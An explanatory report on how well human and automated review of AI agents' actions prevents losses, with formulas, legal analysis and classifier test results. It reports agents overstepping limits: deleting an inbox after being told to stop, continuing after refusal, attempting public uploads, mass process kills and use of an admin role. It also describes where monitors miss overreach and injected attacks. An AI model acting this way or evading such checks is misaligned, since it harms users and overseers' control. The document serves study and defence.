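# Human review before AI agents act: how much harm it prevents and what loss remains

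## What review before a loss is and how its effect is counted

Pre-loss review is a safeguard in which a person checks an AI agent's proposed action, plan or finished work before it can cause a loss. An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that carries out tasks by calling tools, such as a command line, a database or a payment service. An agent changes things, whereas a chatbot produces text that its user can ignore. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) notes that these changes sometimes go beyond what anyone intended. Review matters most for consequential actions, which change something outside the conversation and are hard or impossible to undo, such as deleting a table, making a bank transfer or emailing a customer.

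The idea of having a person approve an agent's actions in advance is about as old as agents built on language models. In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper from the GPT-4 era, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues called user approval a standard way to limit egregious failures. They imagined an assistant that is told to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake but buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. Requiring the assistant to ask before spending money would have prevented the purchase, provided the user read the request. They also worried that a busy user's approval would become a "rubber stamp".

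### How an agent's action takes effect

The AI model inside an agent requests operations, and a separate program runs them. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the sequence for its Claude models. The model produces a structured request that names a tool and gives its arguments. The program reads the request, runs the operation and returns the result, and the model then produces its next request or a final answer. For example, if a user asks an agent to clear old test records out of a database, the model's output names the database tool and contains a delete command. The records stay in the database until the program runs that command.

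A person can review an action after it is requested and before it is carried out. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes a design in which the system pauses the action, shows the reviewer some context, records the decision and then proceeds accordingly.

The software that runs the agent's tools has to enforce the pause. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and kept going when she told it to stop. Her instruction was only more text for the model to process, and nothing in the software blocked the deletions.

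Some tools leave no chance for review before they run. Anthropic runs web searches and certain code on its own servers, and the operation has usually finished before the customer's application receives any record of it. When an agent asks about an irreversible action that it has already taken, the exchange is notification rather than control, according to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026).

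### Approving an action, a plan or finished work

An agent usually seeks approval for a single action through a permission prompt, which asks its user to approve or refuse that action. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the company's coding agent, Claude Code, asked by default before it ran a command or modified a file. In August 2026, Anthropic began to replace these prompts on several plans with an automated reviewer, a separate model that allows or blocks actions in place of a person. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes two versions of approval in Amazon's Bedrock Agents service. The user can either confirm the action as it stands or take back control and change its parameters before it runs. The great advantage of a prompt is that it can show the exact command, but a person who sees every tool call may miss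 the one that matters among hundreds.

Approval of a plan comes earlier. The agent lists the steps it means to take, and a person accepts, edits or rejects the list before any of them runs. This catches misunderstandings with little effort. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), suggests that editing a plan may be more productive than simply approving or rejecting it. But a plan leaves out detail. A reviewer who reads "Delete the old test records" cannot tell whether the command that follows will name the test database or the one that holds customers' orders.

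Sign-off on finished work happens after the agent has produced something and before anyone releases it. Software companies already work this way with pull requests, which are packages of proposed code changes. Hsu and colleagues cite a report from the payments company Stripe that each week it merges more than 1,300 agent-produced pull requests after human review. The reviewer sees the whole result but can still miss faults in it. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a controlled study of 36 people doing programming tasks with an agent, found that participants were often highly confident while missing defects that produced no visible failure.

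Checking finished work counts as pre-loss review only if the work is released in a separate, later step. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) sorts how software developers oversee agents into control in advance, joint planning, real-time monitoring and review after execution. Review after execution may cover a draft that nobody has sent or a command that has already wiped a disk, and it can prevent harm only in the case of the draft. *AgentClick* (2026), a review layer for agents that run in a terminal, allows review in time to prevent harm, because the user can rewrite an email draft and give reasons for the changes before the email is sent.

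One system can combine these checks. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype, using the example of an employee who needs a shuttle to work. The employee corrects the agent's plan so that it uses the right booking link, later approves the booking, and afterwards traces the agent's steps to verify that it booked the correct shuttle. The last check is worth making, but it comes after the booking, which the employee can at best cancel.

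In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, 30.8% of survey respondents reviewed changes step by step, while some interviewees let the agent run and looked at the output at the end.

### Preventing a loss and paying for one

The word "pre-loss" comes from insurance. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) uses an underwriting model to price the losses that agents cause. It separates the premium, which transfers a loss to someone else, from controls such as review, which prevent the loss. If an agent wipes a customer database and an insurer pays the owner $50,000, the insurer has lost that money and the data are still gone, but a reviewer who refused the deletion would have prevented both losses.

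Refunds, lawsuits and restored backups also count as responses after a loss. They can reduce the loss or shift it to another party, and they matter a great deal when review comes too late. Shavit and colleagues therefore concluded that actions people can review only afterwards should be easier to reverse than actions that require approval.

To measure how much loss a control prevents, we first need to know the expected loss it guards against, which is the probability of a loss multiplied by its average size. In one worked example, Xu and colleagues put the probability of failure at 22.1% and the amount at stake at $29,200, so the expected loss is about $6,450.

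Average loss does not distinguish steady small losses from a rare disaster. Suppose one agent loses $10,000 on every job, while another loses $1,000,000 on one job in a hundred and nothing on the rest. Both have an expected loss of $10,000 per job. Tail loss, which insurers write as CVaR95, is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. It is $10,000 for the first agent and $200,000 for the second. A firm that could not survive a million-dollar loss should care more about tail loss than about the average.

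### The formula for what remains

Two quantities determine how much of the expected loss review removes. Reach is the share of expected loss that comes from actions a reviewer sees while someone can still stop them. Catch rate is the share of harmful actions shown to a reviewer that the reviewer stops. Reach depends mostly on how the agent works and where its software pauses, and catch rate on the person and on what the screen shows. Multiplied together, they give the share of the loss that review avoids. What is left is the residual loss:

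Residual loss = expected loss × (1 − reach × catch rate)

Suppose a company's agents would cause an expected loss of $1,000,000 a year without review. Reach is 70%, so $700,000 of that comes from actions a reviewer sees in time. The catch rate is 60%, so review avoids $420,000 and $580,000 remains. Of the remaining loss, $280,000 comes from actions a reviewer approved and $300,000 from actions no reviewer saw in time. Better training or clearer prompts for reviewers can reduce only the $280,000, so the $300,000 would remain even if reviewers caught every harmful action they saw.

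The formula assumes that the harmful actions a reviewer stops would have caused as much loss, on average, as those the reviewer lets through. It also assumes that the agent does not carry out an action the reviewer has refused. In the incidents that *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) collects, the most common intervention failure among systems with less autonomy (25 of 42) was that the agent continued or even escalated after the user pushed back. If a reviewer refuses a deletion and the agent carries it out another way, that deletion does not count as stopped.

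Review also costs something. Review cost is the reviewer's time, priced at labour cost, plus the cost of the delay. A false rejection is a reviewer's refusal of an action that was harmless and wanted, and its price is the work that then goes undone or has to start again. So:

Net benefit = loss avoided − review cost − cost of false rejections

Suppose, again with invented figures, that the company's reviewers handle 25,000 requests a year at three minutes each. That takes 1,250 hours, which costs $100,000 at $80 an hour. Delay costs another $50,000. The reviewers also wrongly refuse 500 requests, at a cost of $80 each, or $40,000 in total. Review avoids $420,000 in losses, so its net benefit is $420,000 − $150,000 − $40,000 = $230,000. If the reach were only 30%, the same reviewers doing equally good work would avoid $180,000, and the company would be $10,000 worse off than with no review.

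A catch rate means little without the rate of false rejections, because a reviewer who refuses everything has a perfect catch rate. Yan therefore reports both the share of overreach (agent actions beyond what the user asked for) that reviewers blocked and the share of required actions that they allowed. The 34 participants in Yan's study who had to approve every action in a simulated day blocked 59.6% of overreach and allowed 94.1% of required actions.

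### Why approval rates and action counts mislead

Companies can calculate an approval rate from their logs, but it is not enough to determine the catch rate. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Suppose that 3% of prompts were harmful. A reviewer who refused exactly those prompts would approve 97%, but so would a reviewer who refused 3% at random and caught, on average, only 3% of the harmful ones. Measuring the catch rate also requires knowing the prevalence, the share of reviewed actions that are harmful, which ordinary logs do not record.

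The same caution applies to high rejection rates. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests that they read the plans. But a user may reject a plan because it is dangerous or because another approach would be neater, and the percentage does not separate the two.

Measuring a catch rate requires actions already known to be harmful. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command, which the test setup never ran. The testers refused it 143 times, a catch rate of 13.6%. This result is much better evidence of inattention than the 97% figure. IMDA rightly says only that a low rate of human overrides may signal rubber-stamping. Hsu and colleagues recommend that banks plant materially wrong proposals among the real ones and block them before they take effect. They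 argue that if approval turns out to be a formality, the agent has more autonomy in practice than the bank's policy states.

A catch rate measured this way still counts actions, but the formula deals with money. Suppose nine harmful actions would cost $1,000 each and a tenth would cost $991,000. A reviewer who stops the nine small ones has a catch rate of 90% but saves only 0.9% of the loss. Stopping only the large one would save 99.1%, with a catch rate of 10%.

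Real tasks can be nearly this lopsided. The $29,200 figure above comes from DataSync, a task in which a coding agent fixes how a program reads dates and then runs a migration, a bulk rewrite of records, on a live database. Of the agent's ten actions, only the code edit and the migration change anything. Six others only read files, one runs tests, and one checks the database at the end. Xu and colleagues estimated the probability of failure at 5.9% after the edit and the tests, rising to 22.6% with the migration. A reviewer who blocked the edit but approved the migration would have stopped half of the actions that changed anything but prevented little of the expected loss.

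Yan's results are mixed on whether people pay more attention when the stakes are higher. Of the 34 participants who were asked to approve each action separately, 30 allowed an unrequested phone call to the airport, which could do little damage, and only 7 allowed a public post announcing that the user was travelling. If reviewers consistently stopped the more harmful actions, review would save more money than the count of stopped actions implies. Yet 12 of the 34 allowed $12 of unrequested travel insurance, and the same number allowed the agent to permanently delete a work timesheet, read bank transactions and read private messages.

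## The case for requiring a person's approval, and the objection that it mainly moves blame

Lawmakers and AI companies still treat a person's approval as a basic safeguard, even though reviewers miss many harmful actions. Their case depends on how much harm an agent can do when it takes a consequential action that nobody had a chance to refuse.

### Why some actions should wait for a person

Asking a person first takes a little time on every action, while a single wrong payment or deletion can do more harm than years of such delays. Shavit and colleagues therefore argued that some decisions, such as a large and irreversible financial transaction, may be too important to delegate if there is even a small chance of error. They also pointed out that rare errors add up over a long task. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, with independent errors, has about a 40% chance of making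 at least one mistake in 50 steps. Requiring approval just before an irreversible step gives a person a chance to notice earlier mistakes.

A reviewer may also know something that the agent does not. Suppose an agent is about to pay an invoice that matches the order exactly, but the clerk reviewing the payment knows that the goods arrived broken and her company is disputing the bill. Nobody wrote the dispute down, so the agent made no error with the information it had, and a more capable model would have paid too. Such gaps are normal because, as Shavit and colleagues observed, people do not want to recount their lives to get help with a cake.

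In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) sharply criticise how companies organise oversight, but they accept that someone has to judge an agent's actions as it works. Developers build agents to work without step-by-step instructions, so they cannot list and test every sequence of actions in advance.

Supporters also want someone to answer for the result. Shavit and colleagues argued that at least one person, company or other legal entity should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm that an agent causes, so that somebody has a reason to prevent it. An approval record shows who allowed an action and when. People affected by the action may care about this too. X0PA, a recruitment software company whose practice IMDA describes, uses agents to assess job applicants but leaves shortlisting and final selection to human recruiters, so a rejected applicant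 can at least ask the person who made the decision why they made it.

### What governments and companies ask for

The European Union's AI Act contains the best-known legal requirement for human oversight. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text, which covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants. A coding agent does not fall under it merely because it could delete a valuable database. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, guard against relying on it too much, override it and stop it.

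These are mostly powers to intervene, and a system can in principle comply without asking anyone before it acts. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in camera footage against a database. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum. A second reviewer helps most when the two reviewers miss different false matches. If each catches 60% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, together they catch 84%. The second reviewer adds nothing if the same resemblance fools both.

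Article 14 is law, but nobody has to follow it yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems after delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities made compliance more burdensome than lawmakers had expected. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private company could therefore keep using an agent it bought in 2026 for years without Article 14 ever applying to the agent.

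Singapore's framework for agents comes much closer to the permission prompt, though it is voluntary. The government launched it on 22 January 2026, according to Conventus Law. IMDA recommends approval before high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data, and before irreversible ones, such as sending messages or making payments. It also recommends approval when an agent does something unusual, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. Users can add their own limits, such as a maximum price for purchases. For high-risk actions, a company can require the reviewer to write a justification before approving or rejecting. If the system cannot reach the reviewer, it should refuse the action by default.

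IMDA concedes that people can't practically oversee everything agents do at scale. One of its examples, a coding agent from the Chinese technology company Tencent, shows how companies limit how often an agent asks for approval. The agent reads files without asking. Permission to edit files lasts for one session, and permission to run a shell command can be permanent for that project or command. Later uses then need no approval unless automated monitoring flags them as suspicious. A company can therefore truthfully say that it requires approval even if an employee approved a command once and the agent has run it many times since.

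In September 2026, Microsoft released the *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, Microsoft AI's 37-page draft on model behaviour, for public consultation. It intends the code to guide model development from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, described it as a kind of constitution for future models (Reuters, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*). The draft ranks human control above finishing a task (THE Journal, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*). Under the draft, a model must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around the rules.

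If Microsoft can train models to behave this way, refusals will be more effective, because the agent will stop instead of looking for another way to do the same thing. But the reviewer still has to notice that something is wrong.

Neither Article 14 nor IMDA's guidance on human oversight sets a minimum catch rate or requires testing reviewers with actions known to be harmful. IMDA's guidance comes closest, since it suggests tracking override rates, how long reviewers take, and which reviewers' decisions differ sharply from their colleagues'. These are useful warning signs, but a reviewer who answers in four seconds may be careless or may have a very simple request, and nobody stands out if the whole team approves everything. Shavit and colleagues had already listed as open questions how to evaluate human oversight and whether minimum review times would prevent rubber-stamping.

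### What the Hand formula says about approval

An approval requirement can also come from the law of negligence, which makes people pay for harm they cause through carelessness. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand, deciding a case about a barge that broke loose and sank, proposed a way to tell whether someone had been careless. A person who skips a precaution is negligent if its burden is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss:

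Burden < probability × loss

The right-hand side is the expected loss. If a $100 lock would prevent a theft that has a 1% chance of happening and would cost $50,000, the owner should buy the lock, because $100 is less than the expected loss of $500.

In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin, a lawyer who specialises in AI governance, applies the formula to people who oversee AI. Htin thinks the burden is the hardest part to define. If a hospital buys a tool because it detects tumours from patterns in scans that no doctor can see, the doctor cannot verify its findings by eye, and the burden of doing so becomes practically infinite. Courts then have little basis for saying what a reasonable doctor should have done, and may infer from the accident alone that someone was careless.

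The size of the benefit is just as uncertain. The simple formula fits a lock that always works. For a precaution that works only some of the time, we should compare its burden with the loss it would actually prevent. For review, that means:

Burden < expected loss × reach × catch rate

For the invented company from the previous section, review costs $190,000 a year, including delay and false rejections. Only $700,000 of the $1,000,000 in expected losses comes from actions a reviewer would see in time to stop, so review is worth its cost only if the catch rate is above about 27%.

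Measured catch rates are both above and below that threshold. At the 13.6% Anthropic found with its paid testers, review would prevent about $95,000 in losses, half its cost. At the 59.6% in Yan's study, it would prevent about $417,000. These figures come from different people looking at different prompts, and we can't infer from either how this company's reviewers would do. Until the company measures its own catch rate, nobody can say whether leaving review out would be negligent or sensible.

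The share of harmful actions that reviewers stop also matters in court. A claimant generally has to show that the missing precaution would more likely than not have prevented the harm. If reviewers stop 14% of such actions, the loss would probably have happened anyway, and a company that skipped review might escape liability for skipping it. If they stop 60%, the claimant has a much stronger case. An employee who approved a harmful action was hardly careless if most people in the same job would have missed the problem too, but this is difficult to prove without the figures.

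For a few very costly actions, though, the exact catch rate barely matters. In the database task that Xu and colleagues priced, the migration raised the probability of failure by about 17 percentage points with $29,200 at stake, which adds almost $4,900 to the expected loss. Having an engineer check the migration for half an hour costs $40 at $80 an hour. Leaving aside delay and false rejections, the check pays for itself if engineers stop even 1% of the bad migrations. By contrast, if the user can undo an edit in seconds, a prompt before it may not be worth reading at any catch rate. The Hand formula therefore supports requiring approval for a short list of actions much better than for every action.

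### Who takes the blame when approval fails

Critics think approval requirements can themselves do harm. The best-known name for one such harm comes from the anthropologist Madeleine Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. Elish argued that the human operator of an automated system can similarly protect it by absorbing the blame for its failures, despite having had little control over what it did. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues add in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) that blaming the operator can keep a faulty system in use, because everyone believes they have found the fault.

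Htin's main example is the self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car's software had failed to classify the pedestrian correctly, and the safety driver was streaming a television show. Uber settled with the victim's family, while prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide. The driver did neglect the job, but people are bad at watching a system for hours when it almost never needs help.

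The comparison with agents is imperfect, because a permission prompt stops the agent, whereas the car kept moving. A reviewer has the time that the driver lacked, at least for any one request. But in both jobs, the dangerous moment is rare and looks much like all the others. If an employee approves 200 requests a day and gets one badly wrong, the log records that approval under their name. The log is supposed to establish accountability, but it makes the employee easy to blame and obscures the fact that nobody could have read 200 requests properly.

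Refusing to approve an action can also be risky for the reviewer. Htin describes social workers who use predictive software to make child welfare decisions. People blame them for ignoring the data if they override the software and a tragedy follows, and for enforcing its bias if they follow it and it turns out to discriminate. A reviewer in that position will often choose the answer that is easier to defend afterwards, which is usually to agree with the machine.

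Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, extended the argument from individuals to institutions. He examined 41 policies that require human oversight and concluded that people generally cannot do what the policies expect of them. He argued that the requirement also creates a false sense of security, which helps agencies justify tools they should not have adopted.

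If Green is right, an approval rule could increase total losses even though reviewers stop some harmful actions. Suppose an agency would have rejected an agent that causes $1,000,000 a year in expected losses, but accepts it because a person must approve its actions. If review prevents $420,000 of those losses, the agency still takes on $580,000 a year in expected losses that it would otherwise have avoided. The agent's benefits might be worth more than that. Green wrote about software that informs government decisions, not about agents, and it is hard to establish what an agency would have done without the rule.

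Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing agents wears down the abilities that oversight requires. The idea goes back to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who described it as an irony of automation in 1983. As a machine takes over more of the work, its operators get less practice and lose track of what is going on, so they are least prepared when they have to step in.

A programmer who lets an agent write most of her code gets less practice, so she becomes worse at finding faults in it and falls back on shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests. Beginners may never acquire the skill. The agents can get worse as well. If a developer treats users' approvals as a sign of success when training its models, this includes careless approvals from tired users. Training may then favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, and the next reviewer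 will look even less closely.

Working with agents could plausibly erode the skills people need to review them, but the evidence for this is mostly indirect. Mitchell and colleagues draw on decades of research into other kinds of automation, programmers' own accounts, and early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. A more direct test would measure what share of errors the same reviewers catch before and after months of working with agents. Mitchell and colleagues call for more research on how these skills decline in different workplaces.

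They also consider the reply that people will adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. They answer that a search engine returns a document for the user to judge, whereas an agent needs someone to authorise an action partway through a plan. This is convincing for long, complex tasks, but less so for a prompt that shows one payment, its amount and its recipient, which most people can judge about as easily as a search result.

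### Whether better design and real authority answer the objection

Much of the criticism concerns reviewers who lack the time, knowledge or freedom to say no, and companies can change that. Chiodo and colleagues cite four conditions for effective oversight: the reviewer must understand the system, have the self-control to act on their own judgement, have the power to intervene, and want to prevent the harm. The reviewer is only one of the five sources of failure they list. The others are the machine, the workflow, the interface and outside pressures such as unreasonable workplace demands. So blaming the reviewer alone is usually a mistake, and failures under bad conditions don't show that review cannot work.

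Whether reviewers can really refuse an action depends as much on their working conditions as on having a way to reject it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that companies drop targets that reward output over scrutiny, and that the person who reviews an action should not benefit from its approval. Most agents today don't meet the second recommendation, because the reviewer is the user, who wants the task finished. A company can have a colleague approve large payments, but someone using an agent alone at home has no one else to ask.

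Giving reviewers more influence can make responsibility less clear. Chiodo and colleagues compare several ways for a driver to use a route planner. The driver can accept or reject a single route, choose from several, or work out the trip with the planner step by step. Working together makes the best use of what the driver knows and shows more of how the planner reached its result, but it also makes it harder to say afterwards who was responsible for the route. This is awkward for supporters of approval, who want both the reviewer's knowledge and a clear record of who decided. A yes-or-no prompt gives them both for the disputed invoice, but they may have to choose between the two for a complicated project.

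Companies can also test their reviewers with planted errors, as Hsu and colleagues recommend for banks. Mitchell and colleagues propose giving reviewers who miss them a break, a change of task or retraining. The test works even when reviewers don't notice their own fatigue. But planted errors are a form of workplace surveillance, and managers may be tempted to use the scores in performance reviews, which would recreate the problem that Elish described. Reviewers may also learn to recognise the planted errors without getting better at finding real ones.

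Htin would use liability to push companies in this direction. A company that puts a person in charge of an AI system without designing the job around human abilities would be negligent if harm followed. When an AI system causes harm that nobody can explain, courts would presume its developer negligent unless the developer could show that it had followed a recognised risk-management standard. This would shift the pressure from the person who approved the action to the firms that can change the system, usually at much lower cost. But a firm can follow a standard without its reviewers catching anything. Htin recommends a 36-question guide to designing human-AI collaboration, and a company could answer every question well and still have a catch rate of 14%.

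Green's proposal addresses this more directly. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify using one at all and show empirical evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review its reasons. For AI agents, this would mean measuring reviewers' catch rate before anyone relies on it. Whoever wants to use the agent would bear the burden of proof, which seems right to the extent that human approval is the reason for considering the agent safe.

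Despite the objection, there is still a case for pausing before a few irreversible actions, because a mediocre reviewer still stops some bad migrations and the clerk still knows about the broken goods. But the objection is right that a person clicking "approve" does not prove the company took reasonable care. Someone should answer for the result, but it need not be the person who clicked. Shavit and colleagues accepted that the accountable party could be a company, and the company decides how many requests each reviewer gets and whether anyone can safely refuse one.

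## The case for replacing routine approvals with automated checks

A company whose reviewers get too many requests can send them fewer. Anthropic and OpenAI have done this for their coding agents by letting an automated reviewer decide most of the requests that used to go to the user. Both present this as safer for most users, as well as more convenient.

### Why developers stopped approving each action

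Anthropic argues that permission prompts require developers to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, often in the middle of other work. Most of the commands are harmless, so people get used to clicking through. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that approval fatigue, the decline in a reviewer's attention as requests accumulate, appeared within weeks. An automated reviewer avoids this decline. In Anthropic's trial with paid testers, its catch rate stayed level through long sessions while the testers' fell.

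Constant approval prompts can also undermine other protections. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that OpenAI built an automated reviewer for Codex, its coding agent, because users who are tired of approving ordinary network requests may switch off all restrictions or write rules that approve far too much. Even an imperfect reviewer would protect these users better than a strict one they turn off, as long as they kept using it.

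Automated review also lets an agent work while nobody is watching. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, who started an agent at 10 p.m. It ran until 5 a.m. and produced three pull requests. If the agent had needed his approval for each command, it would have stopped at the first one until he woke up.

An agent can't be relied on to review its own requests. Trębacz and colleagues point out that optimising a model to complete tasks pushes it to treat an approval as another obstacle. A separate model can be used only to decide whether an action should run, and developers can test and improve it separately from the agent.

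Anthropic, where an automated reviewer checks Claude Code's actions by default, gives three examples of actions the reviewer blocked. In one, after an upload to an internal drive failed, the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. In another, the agent tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods (groups of running programs) and queued deletions that would have shut down training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. In the third, an employee asked for read-only access to billing, and the agent tried to use a role with full administrative control. Anthropic picked these examples from the reviewer's successes, so they can't be used to estimate how often it fails, but the second shows that a single block can save a great deal of money.

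### How auto mode decides

Anthropic calls its version auto mode, and the model that does the reviewing is the classifier. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* sets out a fixed order of checks, in which the first one that applies settles the matter:

1. The software applies any rules that the user or company has written, which can allow an action, forbid it or require a prompt. Auto mode suspends rules broad enough to allow any code at all, because the riskiest commands would otherwise skip the classifier.
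2. Reading files and editing files in the project folder go ahead without review, apart from a few protected locations.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including most shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services.

The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's tool calls, except for simple lookups. The software removes the agent's own explanations so that they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision. It also removes tool results, because a web page or file may contain a prompt injection, which is text planted to hijack the agent. A separate program scans those results and warns the agent about suspicious ones.

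The classifier isn't given the agent's messages or the tool results, so if a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job abc123, it can't determine whether the agent looked up that name or made it up. But Anthropic found that the classifier was worse at spotting overreach when it was also given that information. When it was given only the tool calls, it missed the least overreach but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

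By default, the classifier blocks actions such as sending sensitive data to outside addresses, mass-deleting cloud storage, changing live systems, and irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session. The user can clear most of these blocks by asking for the exact action. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* gives the example of a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of a project's code. A request to "force-push this branch" authorises it, but "clean up the repo" is too general. The user cannot clear a few of the blocks, including the one on leaking data, without leaving auto mode or running the command personally.

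After a block, the agent looks for a safer way to do the task. The user sees a notification and can approve the blocked action by hand. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the software goes back to asking the user. Auto mode resumes once the user approves an action. Users can't change either limit. When a session runs as part of a script, there is nobody to ask. Anthropic's March design ended such a session when it reached a limit, but the current software only refuses the action and lets the agent continue.

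### From preview to default in five months

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced auto mode on 24 March as a research preview for Team plan customers. Anthropic then still recommended using it in isolated environments. All Claude Code users had access by 10 July, and on 14 August auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Users who had already chosen another default kept it unless they agreed to switch.

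On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week in most Claude apps on those three plans. A newer version of Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists it as the starting mode for Claude Code in the terminal and VS Code, and doesn't limit this to particular plans.

The August test results cover only Claude Code, so extending automated checks to other products goes further than the published evidence. There is still a good argument for doing so. In *How we contain Claude across products*, Anthropic observes that an office worker with no technical training shouldn't have to judge shell commands, so asking that person to approve them achieves little. But an agent that handles email and documents can do different kinds of harm from a coding agent, and a miss rate measured on coding may not apply to it.

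### Codex's Auto-review

OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex in April 2026. Codex normally works inside a sandbox, where the operating system restricts what a program can access. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the automated reviewer considers only actions that the sandbox or approval settings don't already permit, such as contacting a new website or editing a file outside the project.

Trębacz and colleagues give an example of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. The agent found a safer route after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after three. Manual approval would have interrupted someone for all 720, so automated review cut interruptions in this example from 720 to three, a factor of 240. This comparison measures convenience and doesn't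 show whether any of the 713 approvals were mistakes.

The two companies made opposite choices about what information their reviewers receive. Auto-review receives tool results and the agent's visible messages, but not the agent's hidden reasoning, and it can look up missing facts itself. It could therefore check where the name of job abc123 came from. However, hostile text in a tool result can reach the reviewer as well as the agent.

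Codex also hands control back somewhat differently. Within a single turn, it interrupts the agent after three refusals in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. A user can overrule a refusal for one exact action, but Auto-review checks the action again and may still refuse it. OpenAI lists the user as the default reviewer in Codex, with Auto-review as an option.

### How a sandbox limits damage

A sandbox can block an action without assessing whether it is wise. As OpenAI describes it, the operating system starts each command with reduced permissions, and every program the command starts inherits the same limits. By default, Codex can read files almost anywhere but can write only in the project folder and has no internet access. If a command tries to upload a customer list, the connection fails, whether the agent made a mistake or followed an attacker's instructions.

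A reviewer makes a loss less likely, while a sandbox limits its size. Sandboxes are especially useful against rare, very large losses, because these usually involve an agent reaching something it never needed. A sandbox also reduces the number of approvals. Anthropic found that its sandbox for Claude Code cut permission prompts by 84%, since most commands could run inside it without approval.

But a sandbox protects against only the actions it restricts. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* states that Claude Code's sandbox is off by default and covers only shell commands, not the agent's own file tools or its connections to outside services. Sandboxed commands can still read most of the machine, including files that store passwords and keys, unless the user blocks this. The sandbox also doesn't work directly on Windows, whereas *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) reports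 that Codex enforces its limits on Windows, macOS and Linux.

A sandbox allows every action within its limits, whether good or bad. An agent that can write to the project folder can delete everything in it. If the agent's job is to change records in a live database, a sandbox that blocks access to the database also prevents the agent from doing its job. OpenAI (2026) combines sandboxing with approvals internally. Codex can reach a list of known addresses, can't reach certain others, and needs approval for unfamiliar ones.

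### How well the automated reviewers did in tests

In March, Anthropic published the classifier's results on three sets of actions: 10,000 ordinary tool calls by employees' agents, 52 real cases of overreach, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. The classifier's first stage gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. Its second stage reasons through only the actions that the first one flagged.

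| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overreach missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic data leaks missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The 17% miss rate is the most important number here because it comes from actions that agents really took. It is also very uncertain because it represents only about nine misses, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as approved by the user. For example, it treated a user's request to clean up a pull request as permission for a force-push.

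For its August announcement, Anthropic worked with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, which inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo shared some successful attacks with Anthropic, which then strengthened the classifier. When Apollo tested it again, the miss rate had fallen from 12% to 7%.

That figure includes attacks that Anthropic had seen. Apollo also kept a set of attacks that it never shared. On this set, the new classifier caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. If the old classifier missed 12% of this set too, the new one missed nearly 8%, so most of the improvement seems to extend to new attacks.

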